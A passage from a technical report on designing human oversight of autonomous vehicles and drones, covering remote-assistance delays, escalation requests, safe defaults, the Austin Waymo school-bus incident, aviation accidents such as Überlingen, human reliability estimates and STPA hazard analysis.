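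Trained staff are probably faster than the novices, who sped up with practice. Waymo told the senator in its letter that the average time from request to advice, including the agent's thinking, is "a matter of seconds". But some of its requests are as simple as checking whether a car is clean, and the company did not give a worst-case time. During the San Francisco blackout, waiting in the queue alone could have exceeded any reasonable time limit.

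At 30 mph, a car travels about 7 metres during a half-second delay but 375 metres while a person thinks for 28 seconds. A remote adviser therefore cannot be responsible for avoiding a collision, however good the connection. Waymo leaves that to the car, and Motional's vehicles usually request help when they are stationary or moving very slowly. The senator's concern about delay applies more to Tesla, whose remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

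Operators also slow down when several vehicles need them. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways to guide vehicles through roadworks, with operators handling one to four requests at a time. Vehicles waited least with one request and longest with four, and the operators also differed most from each other with four. A time budget based on one operator helping one vehicle will therefore be too optimistic for a busy control room.

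### What the request should contain

An escalation should contain a specific question, the evidence, the time left and what the machine will do if nobody answers. For example, a car might request permission to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. The request would include views of the road ahead and behind, a warning that one camera is dirty, and notice that the car will pull into a side street if nobody answers within 40 seconds.

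A specific question saves the person from working out why the machine stopped. According to its letter to the senator, Motional goes further and has its vehicles propose a plan, which a human agent can approve or replace. This should speed up the decision, but it may tempt a busy person to approve the plan without checking it, as people often do with requests from coding agents.

The evidence should include the machine's planned actions and the information it lacks. Zoox lets its remote staff see and hear what the vehicle's sensors detect, and also shows them its planned actions. But showing everything makes it harder for the person to find the relevant part before time runs out.

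Knowing the time left helps an operator decide which request to answer first and can prevent unnecessary help. Bogg and Birrell, in *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, tested a display that showed how long a vehicle had been stationary and alerted the operator after 10 seconds. A vehicle that has just stopped may be waiting at a traffic light and need no help. A countdown to the safe default would be even more useful, because the length of a stop may not reflect how dangerous it is.

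Stating the default matters because an operator who doesn't respond is in effect choosing it. If the operator knows that a car will pull into a side street, they can safely leave it and help another. Without that information, they may answer the wrong request first.

Answers also need a time limit, because the road may have changed since the system requested help. May Mobility told the senator that its system blocks expired commands. The system must also make clear when it is ready to take back control, as a participant in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) stressed of remote driving. Otherwise the operator may keep driving longer than necessary or hand back control too soon.

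### Safe defaults and their hazards

Robotaxi companies call their usual default a minimal risk condition, a safe, stopped state that the vehicle seeks when it can't continue. Aurora explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that its trucks must remain safe if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional's vehicles make a controlled stop if they lose their connection, and the company may send somebody to help in person.

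Stopping is safe only in a suitable place. On a fast road, a stationary car may be hit from behind, and on a narrow street it may block an ambulance. The companies evidently expect some cars to stop in bad places. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, to get it out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder. By February 2026 Waymo had used the tool only in training. Tesla gives a similar reason for its low-speed remote driving, which lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to arrive.

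These tools also need a person and a working connection, and the car may have stopped because it had neither. A default action that ends in another request for help only postpones the problem. If many machines take that action at once, their requests lengthen the queue that caused them to stop, as happened with Waymo's cars during the blackout.

A designer should therefore choose a default for each place and situation, and check that the machine can complete it alone. A truck on a motorway might drive on slowly to the next exit, or use the shoulder if a fault makes that too risky, and stop in its lane only if it can do neither. An aircraft cannot stop, so its default has to be a flight path that stays safe until somebody answers or the aircraft can land. The table of anomalies should also list each default, with its severity and whether people can undo it, because recovering from a default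 can be risky, as it was after the false ammonia alarm.

### Acting without asking

Sometimes even a person who reacts quickly can't resolve a problem in time. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports that some researchers found drivers could hardly ever stabilise the car after certain takeovers, and recommended that it stop automatically without asking. In another study, some drivers braked but did nothing else to avoid a collision. Asking such drivers for help uses up time in which the car could have been stopping. Similarly, after a crash, a Waymo car alerts an operator within about a tenth of a second but pulls over whether or not the operator confirms the collision.

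Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns, or concentrate so much on a target that they fly into the ground. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could avoid the ground, the software rolls it upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. By the early 2020s the Air Force had credited the system with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who had lost consciousness in a turn, in a case made public in 2016.

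The designers gave the system three priorities, in this order: do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. Collision avoidance comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept pulling them away from the ground. The software therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have acted. This keeps false alarms low, and the delay adds little risk because the automatic manoeuvre is fast and predictable. The pilot can also override it.

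The number of pilots saved is strong evidence that automatic action can work when people have no time to respond, though it does not show how many crashes the system failed to prevent or how often it intervened needlessly. The approach is harder to copy on a road, where other vehicles and pedestrians move and software cannot calculate the last safe moment so exactly. If a car waited as long as an F-16 does, it would sometimes brake too late, but braking earlier would sometimes be unnecessary.

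### Moving tasks as workload changes

Giving operators fewer tasks when requests start to build up can also help them answer in time. In the 60-second example, software might take over routine requests whenever the expected wait approached 24.5 seconds and leave the others to people. This would shorten the queue without requiring operators to think faster.

Mobility Engineering Technology's *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* describes a program of this kind for military analysts who watch several video feeds. Its "Autonomous Manager" moves tasks between the analyst and automation based on the analyst's performance and physical signs of workload. The developers at Wright State Research Institute tested it in simulation, which let them explore far more scenarios than they could have tried with people.

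A simulated analyst, however, cannot be confused by a task that disappears or forget one that comes back. The tests therefore show how the program's logic behaves but are weak evidence that it would help a real crew. Body signals are also a doubtful trigger because they did poorly in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. The length of the queue is easier to measure and directly affects whether an answer will arrive in time.

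If a task shifts without warning, both sides may believe the other has it, or both may try to do it. Sailors on the USS John S. McCain caused this kind of confusion when they moved the steering control by mistake, and a program that silently moved a task could do the same. Even in ordinary takeovers, it can be unclear who is in control. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6 percent of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system had disengaged.

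Announcing every transfer would reduce the confusion but take up attention just when the operator has least to spare. It would be better for the crew to agree in advance which tasks the software may take, and for a display to show who has each one. The software should take whole tasks before the operator is overloaded, because a half-finished diagnosis is hard to pass on. It should return them only after the queue has stayed short for a while. If it returned them as soon as the queue fell below the limit, the same tasks could move back and forth every few seconds.

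## Guarding against wrong or unexpected human inputs

A fast handover helps only if the person then gives the machine the right input. An operator can give a wrong answer, give the right one after the situation has changed, or not answer at all. They may also send a sensible command without realizing the machine is in a different mode, so the command does something else. Two people, or a person and a program, can also give opposite orders.

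A safeguard against one of these problems may not protect against another. For example, an expiry time blocks late answers but not wrong answers that arrive promptly.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the sequence of events, based partly on video.

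An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

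The car behaved better than most of the human drivers around it until it received the answer, and it could legally have stayed where it was.

Earlier violations in Austin had a different cause. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault.

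The recall report does not mention remote assistance. In January the car stopped and waited, as the correction intended, and moved only after a person gave it a wrong answer. This incident could therefore have happened even if Waymo had completely fixed the original fault.

### Why the car accepted the answer

Autonomous vehicle companies have said that their vehicles reject unsafe advice. In letters to Senator Markey, Zoox said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", and Nuro said its system is designed to override dangerous inputs from remote assistants. Interiano wrote that Aurora's trucks would not accept an unsafe recommendation either. Waymo said it tests its cars' ability to reject suggestions in every software release.

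The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies gave assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice, and argues that the Austin case casts doubt on those assurances. However, Tesla describes limits on remote commands in its letter but does not explicitly say that its cars ignore dangerous advice.

The senator's office has a point, but the companies may be describing a narrower check than their wording suggests. For example, Motional wrote in its letter that a car that detects an object in its planned path will not proceed, whatever the agent suggests. Waymo wrote that its cars are designed to refuse unsafe "path suggestions". A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, but the agent in Austin was answering a question about what kind of vehicle was ahead and what its signals were doing. A car that checked only for obstacles might have found nothing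 wrong with driving on, but the law makes drivers stop for school buses because a child can step out too late for a driver to brake.

A car can also compare an answer with its own estimate of whether the signals are active, but this works poorly when the car is unsure. Suppose an agent wrongly says "No" for 5 percent of buses with active signals, and correctly says "No" for 98 percent of vehicles without them. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, each independent "No" changes the odds as follows:

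new odds that signals are active = old odds × 5/98

Suppose also that wrongly passing a bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. The car should then proceed only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 1 percent.

| Car's estimate before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No"s |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83% | 20% |
| 90% | 31% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.03% |

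A car that is 99 percent sure children are boarding should reject a "No" from the agent. A car that starts at 50 percent has little reason to think the agent is wrong, so the check is weakest when the car is in doubt and most needs help. One "No" still leaves a 4.9 percent chance that children are boarding, nearly five times the limit. The car should then wait or ask someone else, but it will go if the designers let any answer settle the question.

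This may not be what happened in Austin. Waymo says its cars sometimes request context even when they could confidently proceed, and the NTSB has not reported this car's level of confidence. If the car had strong evidence that the signals were active, Waymo should be able to fix the problem by giving that evidence more weight. If it had little evidence, Waymo would need better sensing or a better way to request context.

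### What the investigation has not settled

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, although some headlines blamed human error. Its preliminary account does not cover what images the agent had, how long the agent viewed them, why the agent said "No", or what the car would have done without an answer.

The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active, so "No" could mean either that it is some other vehicle or that its lights are off. An agent who saw traffic passing the bus might also have inferred that the signals were off. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to ask, but the NTSB gives only the order of events and does not say that the cars prompted the question.

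Senator Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The lack of a US licence seems an unlikely explanation because the agent was in Michigan, and the senator's concern about licences relates to Waymo's staff in the Philippines. A slow connection also seems unlikely, because Waymo's usual delay to its US agents is too short to matter much for a bus that stays still while children board, although the connection could have been faulty that day.

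The NTSB has since added a further incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or later. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he also notes that the board's recommendations are not binding.

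On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can act against unsafe vehicles, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's correction worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency said that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. If some of them began with a wrong human answer, correcting the original fault would not have prevented them.

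St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and citations depend on someone recording the violation. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. Other cities may have had unrecorded violations.

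### The Predator B crash near Nogales

Early on 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft that US Customs and Border Protection used to watch the border, crashed near Nogales, Arizona. According to the NTSB's investigation, the ground station had two similar consoles. One was for flying the aircraft and the other for operating its camera, but either could do both. The pilot's console locked up during the flight, so the pilot transferred control to the other one.

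Each console had a lever that controlled the engine's fuel supply when the console flew the aircraft and adjusted the camera's iris when the console operated the camera. The checklist required the pilot to match the lever positions on the two consoles before switching. The pilot did not do this, so the position of the camera lever became a command to cut off the fuel.

The crew saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not realise that the engine had stopped. The pilot cut the radio link, expecting the aircraft to begin its lost-link procedure, in which it would climb and fly a set route until contact returned. This procedure was the aircraft's safe default, but it needed a working engine, so the aircraft continued to descend until it hit the ground. Nobody was hurt.

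The NTSB blamed the pilot's failure to follow the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the control room. The contributing factors it cited included repeated, unresolved console lockups, poor maintenance procedures and weak oversight. In 2007 it made 22 recommendations, including changes to the aircraft system to prevent accidental engine shutdowns and clear warnings when the engine stopped.

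These recommendations sensibly address the design as well as the pilot, because the aircraft's designers had created a hazard that the pilot had to guard against by following a checklist. The pilot also had to remember the step while dealing with a failed console. If the new console had blocked the transfer of control until the levers matched, forgetting the step would only have delayed the transfer. Such a block could be dangerous if a lever had jammed, so the pilot would also need a deliberate way to override it.

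More recent accidents with uncrewed boats may have had similarly mixed causes. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a US Navy drone boat stalled during a test off California and another ran into it. In an earlier test, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, which capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that both incidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside software. This account is weak evidence of what the people did wrong, because it came from an anonymous source and not an official investigation.

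### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and prevents collisions by issuing a climb command to one crew and a descend command to the other. Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued a climb command to the Tupolev's crew and a descend command to the Boeing's.

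The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated the order, and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft therefore descended, and they collided just over half a minute after the first TCAS orders. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have missed each other. The controller did not know what TCAS had ordered, because it did not send its instructions to the ground.

The accident also involved reduced manning. The controller was working at two stations while a colleague rested, an arrangement the company's management had tolerated for years on quiet nights. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and a visual warning of converging aircraft. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call, but could not get through.

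The BFU found that the Tupolev's crew, which obeyed the wrong order, had been working with international rules, national rules and manuals on TCAS that were incomplete and partly contradictory. After the accident, the International Civil Aviation Organization made clear that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Engineers also improved the system's ability to reverse its orders when one crew does the opposite of what they told it to do.

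Earlier, in January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's order to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The incident had not settled the rule for such conflicts.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Using narrower questions is probably the easiest safeguard. In Austin, the car could have shown the agent the question "Is the stop arm out?" with the options "yes", "no" and "can't tell". A mistaken click on "yes" or "can't tell" would only have kept the car waiting. The agent would also have been less likely to misunderstand what "no" meant.

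Narrow questions have drawbacks. A complicated scene may need several, each taking time, and an answer of "can't tell" may leave a car blocking the road. A narrow question also directs the agent's attention to what the designer thought of. An agent asked only about the stop arm may not mention a child behind the bus, so the form should have room for anything else the agent notices.

A second opinion protects against one person's slip, but it uses more staff time. In the earlier example of 25 operators and 1,000 machines, the operators are busy 67 percent of the time. If every answer needed a second person, they would have 2,000 minutes of work an hour and only 1,500 minutes to do it. Having a second person check a tenth of the answers would raise their busy time to only 73 percent. A company should therefore reserve second opinions for answers that allow something dangerous or irreversible,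 such as driving past a school bus. The second person should answer without seeing the first answer, because it could influence them.

Checking a person's answer against sensors is fast and needs no extra staff. It works best when the sensor measures something different from what the person judged, as when a car will not drive into an object even if the person has said the road is clear. These checks can also reject a correct answer. A dirty camera may make a car detect an obstacle that is not there. If the car always follows its camera over the person, it will stay stuck, possibly in front of an ambulance, even when the person correctly says the road is clear. Designers can reduce this problem by requiring a second sensor to confirm the obstacle before the car rejects an answer, but one of the sensors may be unable to detect a real hazard.

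Some systems set limits that no remote command can exceed, such as Tesla's 10 mph cap on remote driving. Tesla told a senator that its staff can take control only when the car is stationary or nearly so, and that its software first checks the connection and the vehicle's health.

These limits make a mistake less serious but do not prevent it. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a crash in Austin in July 2025. A safety monitor in the car had asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up, and drove over the kerb into a metal fence. Another crash under remote control followed in January 2026. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports a third that May, when a car that needed help leaving a dead-end road hit a tree stump. The crash rate is unknown because Tesla has not said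 how often its staff drive remotely, but these crashes show that a low speed limit cannot replace a check on where the car is going.

A strict limit can also block a correct human command. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in rain with a tailwind. Its software blocked reverse thrust until the aircraft's weight was on both main wheels. The rule exists because reverse thrust in flight can destroy an aircraft. But the second set of wheels touched down about nine seconds after the first, which delayed the braking. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing two people. Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions in the changing wind but also cited design features that had limited the use of the brakes.

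A program that blocks dangerous commands will sometimes block safe ones and allow dangerous ones, so the expected-value rule applies here too. Suppose a person overrides the machine 1,000 times and is right 950 times. A block that stops 80 percent of the 50 wrong overrides and 2 percent of the right ones prevents 40 mistakes and causes 19. The block is worth having unless stopping a correct override does more than about twice the harm of allowing a wrong one. When there is time, a delay with a warning, such as asking the operator to confirm the command, may be better than an outright block.

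When two sources can give opposite orders, everyone needs to know beforehand which one to follow. Giving priority to TCAS is reasonable because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their orders and the controller may not know what they are. But crews will occasionally follow TCAS when the controller was right. Controllers also need to know when a crew is responding to TCAS, or they may keep giving orders. Remote operators could adopt a similar rule by giving one person authority over each vehicle at a time and showing everyone else who it is.

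Sometimes the situation can be avoided. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could guarantee compliance, and Shepardson reports that the company refused. Koopman suggests that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

Waymo would have lost some trips under a temporary ban, and people who drove instead might have passed the buses too, as five human drivers did on 12 January. But Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record on school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. He did not have access to the company's data, but even a much smaller difference would support a short ban while engineers looked for the cause. In one case cited by Claims Journal, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

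### Putting operator error into a safety calculation

Engineers who want to know whether these safeguards are good enough need an estimate of how often operators make mistakes. Human reliability analysis, which grew up largely in the nuclear industry, provides one. The simplest calculation is

expected accidents = number of opportunities × chance of operator error × chance that the safeguards fail after that error

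Suppose a fleet asks 1,000 questions a week about buses with active signals, and agents wrongly say "No" to 1 percent of them. If the cars reject 90 percent of the wrong answers, one car a week will pass a bus illegally. If the cars ask mainly when their sensors are uncertain, they may reject only 20 percent, and eight will pass illegally. An engineer who measured the 90 percent figure on ordinary buses would seriously underestimate the danger.

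Analysts often estimate the chance of operator error by starting from a standard rate and adjusting it for working conditions. In SPAR-H, a method published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2005, the standard error rate is 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies this rate by factors for conditions such as stress, time pressure, training and the design of the controls. High stress doubles the rate and a poor display multiplies it by ten, so a diagnosis under both conditions has an error rate of 0.01 × 2 × 10, or 20 percent.

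The method also adjusts for related mistakes, which two people may make if they had the same training or see the same unclear picture. The table applies the method's standard formulas to two people who each have a 20 percent chance of error. In the formulas, p is the second person's usual chance of error.

| How closely the mistakes are related | Chance that the second person errs if the first has | Chance that both err |
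|---|---|---|
| Independent | p = 20% | 4% |
| Moderately | (1 + 6p) / 7 = 31% | 6% |
| Highly | (1 + p) / 2 = 60% | 12% |
| Completely | 100% | 20% |

A second opinion removes four-fifths of the errors if the mistakes are independent, but only two-fifths if they are highly related. Showing the second agent a different camera view could help more than adding a third agent who sees the same one.

Human error rates and multipliers look more exact than they are. Serious operator errors are rare, so many of the standard values rest partly on expert judgement. When researchers compared such estimates with the performance of real nuclear crews in simulators, they found large differences between methods and between analysts using the same method. The rates are even less certain for remote agents, who answer short questions about unfamiliar streets instead of following procedures in a plant they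 know well.

These models also handle omitted steps better than unexpected actions. An analyst could have estimated how often a Predator pilot would skip the lever check, but would have found it harder to foresee that the pilot would then cut the radio link to save an aircraft that had no engine power. Predicting such actions requires analyzing what the operator would believe at the time, which is partly hazard analysis.

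Attributing errors to the person can also hide their causes. *What factors may influence decision-making in the operation of Maritime autonomous surface ships?* (2022), a review of research on uncrewed vehicles, notes that many so-called human errors come from flaws in design, planning or procedures. It gives the example of an airliner that hit a seawall at Boston in 1973. The crew had been trying to interpret the instrument that gave steering guidance, which distracted them from their height, heading and speed.

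The estimates are still useful for comparing two designs, since an error in the standard rate affects both. If one version of a question gives agents a clear view and another gives them a poor one, the ratio between the two error rates may be roughly right even if neither rate is. The company can then replace the estimates with error rates from its own records. Waymo says it logs every interaction and measures whether its agents answer correctly, so it presumably knows how often they are wrong about school buses, but it has not published the figure.

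## Testing the team before and after it is deployed

A safety calculation covers only the mistakes somebody has thought of. Engineers can look for others by analysing the design for hazards before they build the system, running trials with operators before it enters service, and keeping records afterwards.

### Looking for unsafe commands

Traditional hazard analysis covers which parts could break, how likely each failure is, and what would follow. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which every part works as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs normally produced false signals as they unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

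Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, applied STPA to one person supervising several drones. The method has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as a death or a wrecked drone, and the hazards that could cause them, such as two drones flying too close together.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what. Here, software proposes plans, the operator approves or rejects them, and the drones carry them out. The diagram also shows what feedback each controller receives.
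3. For each command, consider four ways it could be unsafe: nobody gives it when it is needed, somebody gives it when it is harmful, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur.

For example, an operator might approve a plan so late that it no longer suits the situation. The plan may have become urgent without anything alerting the operator, or the software may have replaced the plan so often that the operator never finished reviewing one. The analysis produced 130 such scenarios, which led to 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers.

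The same steps work for other vehicles. Hasbullah and Theotokatos (2025), in *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions*, analysed a remotely operated ship and found hazards in the interface between the operator and the ship's software. For instance, the interface might pass on an outdated order or prevent the operator from overriding the software. They relied on secondary data, which they acknowledge may have limited the accuracy of their results.

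### When each leaves the job to the other

Basic STPA examines one controller's command at a time. But two controllers can create a hazard together even if each acts reasonably, so Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* extends the method to look for unsafe combinations. These can include gaps, where nobody does a job, overlaps, where two controllers both do it, and transfers of control that go wrong. They can also include mismatches, where one party has the authority to act but another is responsible for the result.

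Suppose an operator supervises a drone over two radio links, one for video and one for commands, and the video link fails. The operator sees a blank screen, concludes that the drone has lost contact, and expects it to fly home by itself. But the drone still receives a signal on the command link, so it keeps following the old route and waits for orders. The table shows the possible combinations for the return command.

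| Operator | Drone's software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does not order a return | Does not start one | Gap: the drone flies on until its battery runs low |
| Orders a return | Does not start one | Safe if the order arrives in time |
| Does not order a return | Starts one | Safe if the route is clear |
| Orders a return to a nearby field | Starts one to its base | Overlap: the drone may switch between two routes |

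If the video comes back while the drone is flying home, the software might release control before the operator is ready, leaving nobody in charge. If the command link also fails, the operator may still be responsible for keeping the drone away from other aircraft, but only the software can steer it.

The gap arises because the operator and the software define a lost link differently, and the operator cannot see which definition the software is using. A message such as "No video: returning in 20 seconds unless you cancel" would close this gap. The designers should then repeat the analysis, because the countdown adds the risk that a distracted operator fails to cancel a return through a storm. The analysis also suggests cutting the video link while leaving the command link working, a test that engineers might not otherwise run. The crew of the Predator B that crashed near Nogales made a similar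 mistake when they relied on a lost-link procedure that could not work without an engine.

This example has only one command. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) shows that with two controllers and two commands, there are 16 combinations of giving and withholding them. With three controllers and four commands, there are 4,096. Kopeikin wrote an algorithm that starts with broad groups of combinations to keep the number manageable, and automates part of the search.

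### What the team methods have found

Kopeikin tried the extended method on a system in which crewed aircraft work with uncrewed ones. The method found causes of unsafe behaviour that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues explain in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that the method considers nine kinds of team interaction, such as transferring authority and keeping a shared understanding. This exposes unsafe combinations that a more general model would hide. Kopeikin developed and tested the method, so a test by an independent team would be stronger evidence.

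In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) used a related method called STPA-Coordination on a Norwegian military course for drone operators. The operators managed up to three drones and took turns directing the mission and looking after the vehicles. When they swapped roles, they sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, which delayed their work. They also sometimes received so many alerts that they missed some or responded late.

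The drones responded automatically and reliably to a lost link or a low battery, but operators were unsure whether the drones would continue their tasks and which sensors they would prioritize. A safe default can therefore work reliably even when the operator doesn't know what the machine will do next.

The detailed analysis covers one session, on 1 February 2024, and does not give a rate for any of these problems. Stensrud and colleagues say that using the method in training improved coordination, but they report no comparison with operators who trained without it.

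There is better evidence that basic STPA finds real flaws. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which specialists from the FAA, EASA, NASA and other bodies applied STPA to real systems. Without knowing which problems had already appeared in service, they found flaws that separate teams using standard methods had overlooked. MIT summarises a 2022 study with a similar result. Two teams analysed the same industrial system without knowing about its past accidents, and the STPA team identified causes that the team using a standard method missed.

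John Thomas co-wrote the handbook and both studies, so the studies are not fully independent. Thomas and Van Houdt also warn that a team usually needs an experienced facilitator, and that the FAA had no guidance for companies that wanted to submit an STPA analysis. A small company may therefore find it hard to do the analysis well or to get credit for it.

### Hazards without probabilities

*A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021) notes that STPA is a qualitative method. It can show that an operator and a drone might each wait for the other, but not how often this will happen. Counting hazards does not show how often they will occur either. In a 2016 study of automatic parking that MIT summarises, designs with high automation had 50 percent more unsafe commands to prevent, but they would not necessarily have 50 percent more accidents, because some of those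 commands may almost never occur.

Leveson and Thomas consider failure probabilities unsuitable for software and people because neither fails at random as worn parts do. They also point out that these probabilities can be badly wrong even for hardware. One manufacturer calculated that its aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

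This is a good reason to distrust a very small calculated probability, but a designer with 130 scenarios still has to decide which to fix first. Gregorian and Yoo propose ranking hazards by how effectively the design can control them, so the designer doesn't have to guess how likely they are. A company that chooses between a person and a machine by comparing expected losses also needs error rates, which it has to get by watching people work.

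### Designing a realistic trial

Johnson and colleagues warn that a simulation reveals only what the researchers choose to test, so the faults tested should come from the hazard analysis. The trial also has to reproduce the conditions that make faults hard to handle.

Operators should do all their usual monitoring and planning during the trial so that their workload is realistic. Neogi and colleagues describe a computer simulation of a drone delivery service in which one vehicle's battery was weakening. No method of monitoring it was perfectly accurate, and when work built up, the simulated staff put off their checks until it was too late. Skipping a check usually has no visible effect in real operations, so only a trial that includes a fault will show that people have stopped checking.

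Test faults should be rare and unannounced, because operators who expect a fault every ten minutes will look for one. Operators should agree beforehand that faults may occur, but not know when or in which session. Some faults should have no written procedure. Neogi and colleagues cite research on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 percent of these incidents, and in over 45 percent of those cases the pilots had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction.

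Tests should include several faults at once, and some of them should share a cause, because real faults often do. A test with a single car at a dark traffic light would not have prepared Waymo for the San Francisco blackout.

A trial should use the smallest crew the rules permit, with some of its members on a break. If a control room normally has 25 operators but the rules allow 20 at night, the trial should use 20. At the time of the Überlingen mid-air collision, the controller was covering two stations while a colleague rested.

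Tests should include some faults near the end of a night shift, after hours when nothing has happened, because a rested crew's performance in the morning provides little evidence of how tired operators will respond.

Small differences between a simulator and the real machine can change what people do. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at an Austrian university whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. An aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not show this, so pilots braked harder and for longer. Stensrud and colleagues add that simulators lack the time pressure and emotional stress of real situations. Engineers should therefore repeat some of the tests with real machines where a mistake would do little harm.

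Before the trial starts, the researchers need to define failure. A sensible definition is that the crew failed if it did not make the system safe before harm would have occurred, even if it pressed a button within the time allowed. The researchers should also record how much time was left, so that they can distinguish a success with two seconds to spare from a comfortable one.

### What a small trial can prove

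Suppose a crew handles 20 faults without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)^20. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 14 percent, so at 95 percent confidence the crew's failure rate could still be as high as one in seven. If the crew handles more faults without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of faults.

| Independent trials | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures | After one failure |
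|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a failure, or about 473 if one trial fails. The European study of airline pilots had 14 crews, and even 14 perfect results would have been consistent with a failure rate of 19 percent.

The trials must also be independent, and ten trials with the same person are not. Suppose 30 operators do ten trials each, and results from the same operator have a correlation of 0.2. By a standard formula, the 300 trials give about as much information as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 107, independent trials. The upper limit then rises from 1 percent to 2.8 percent.

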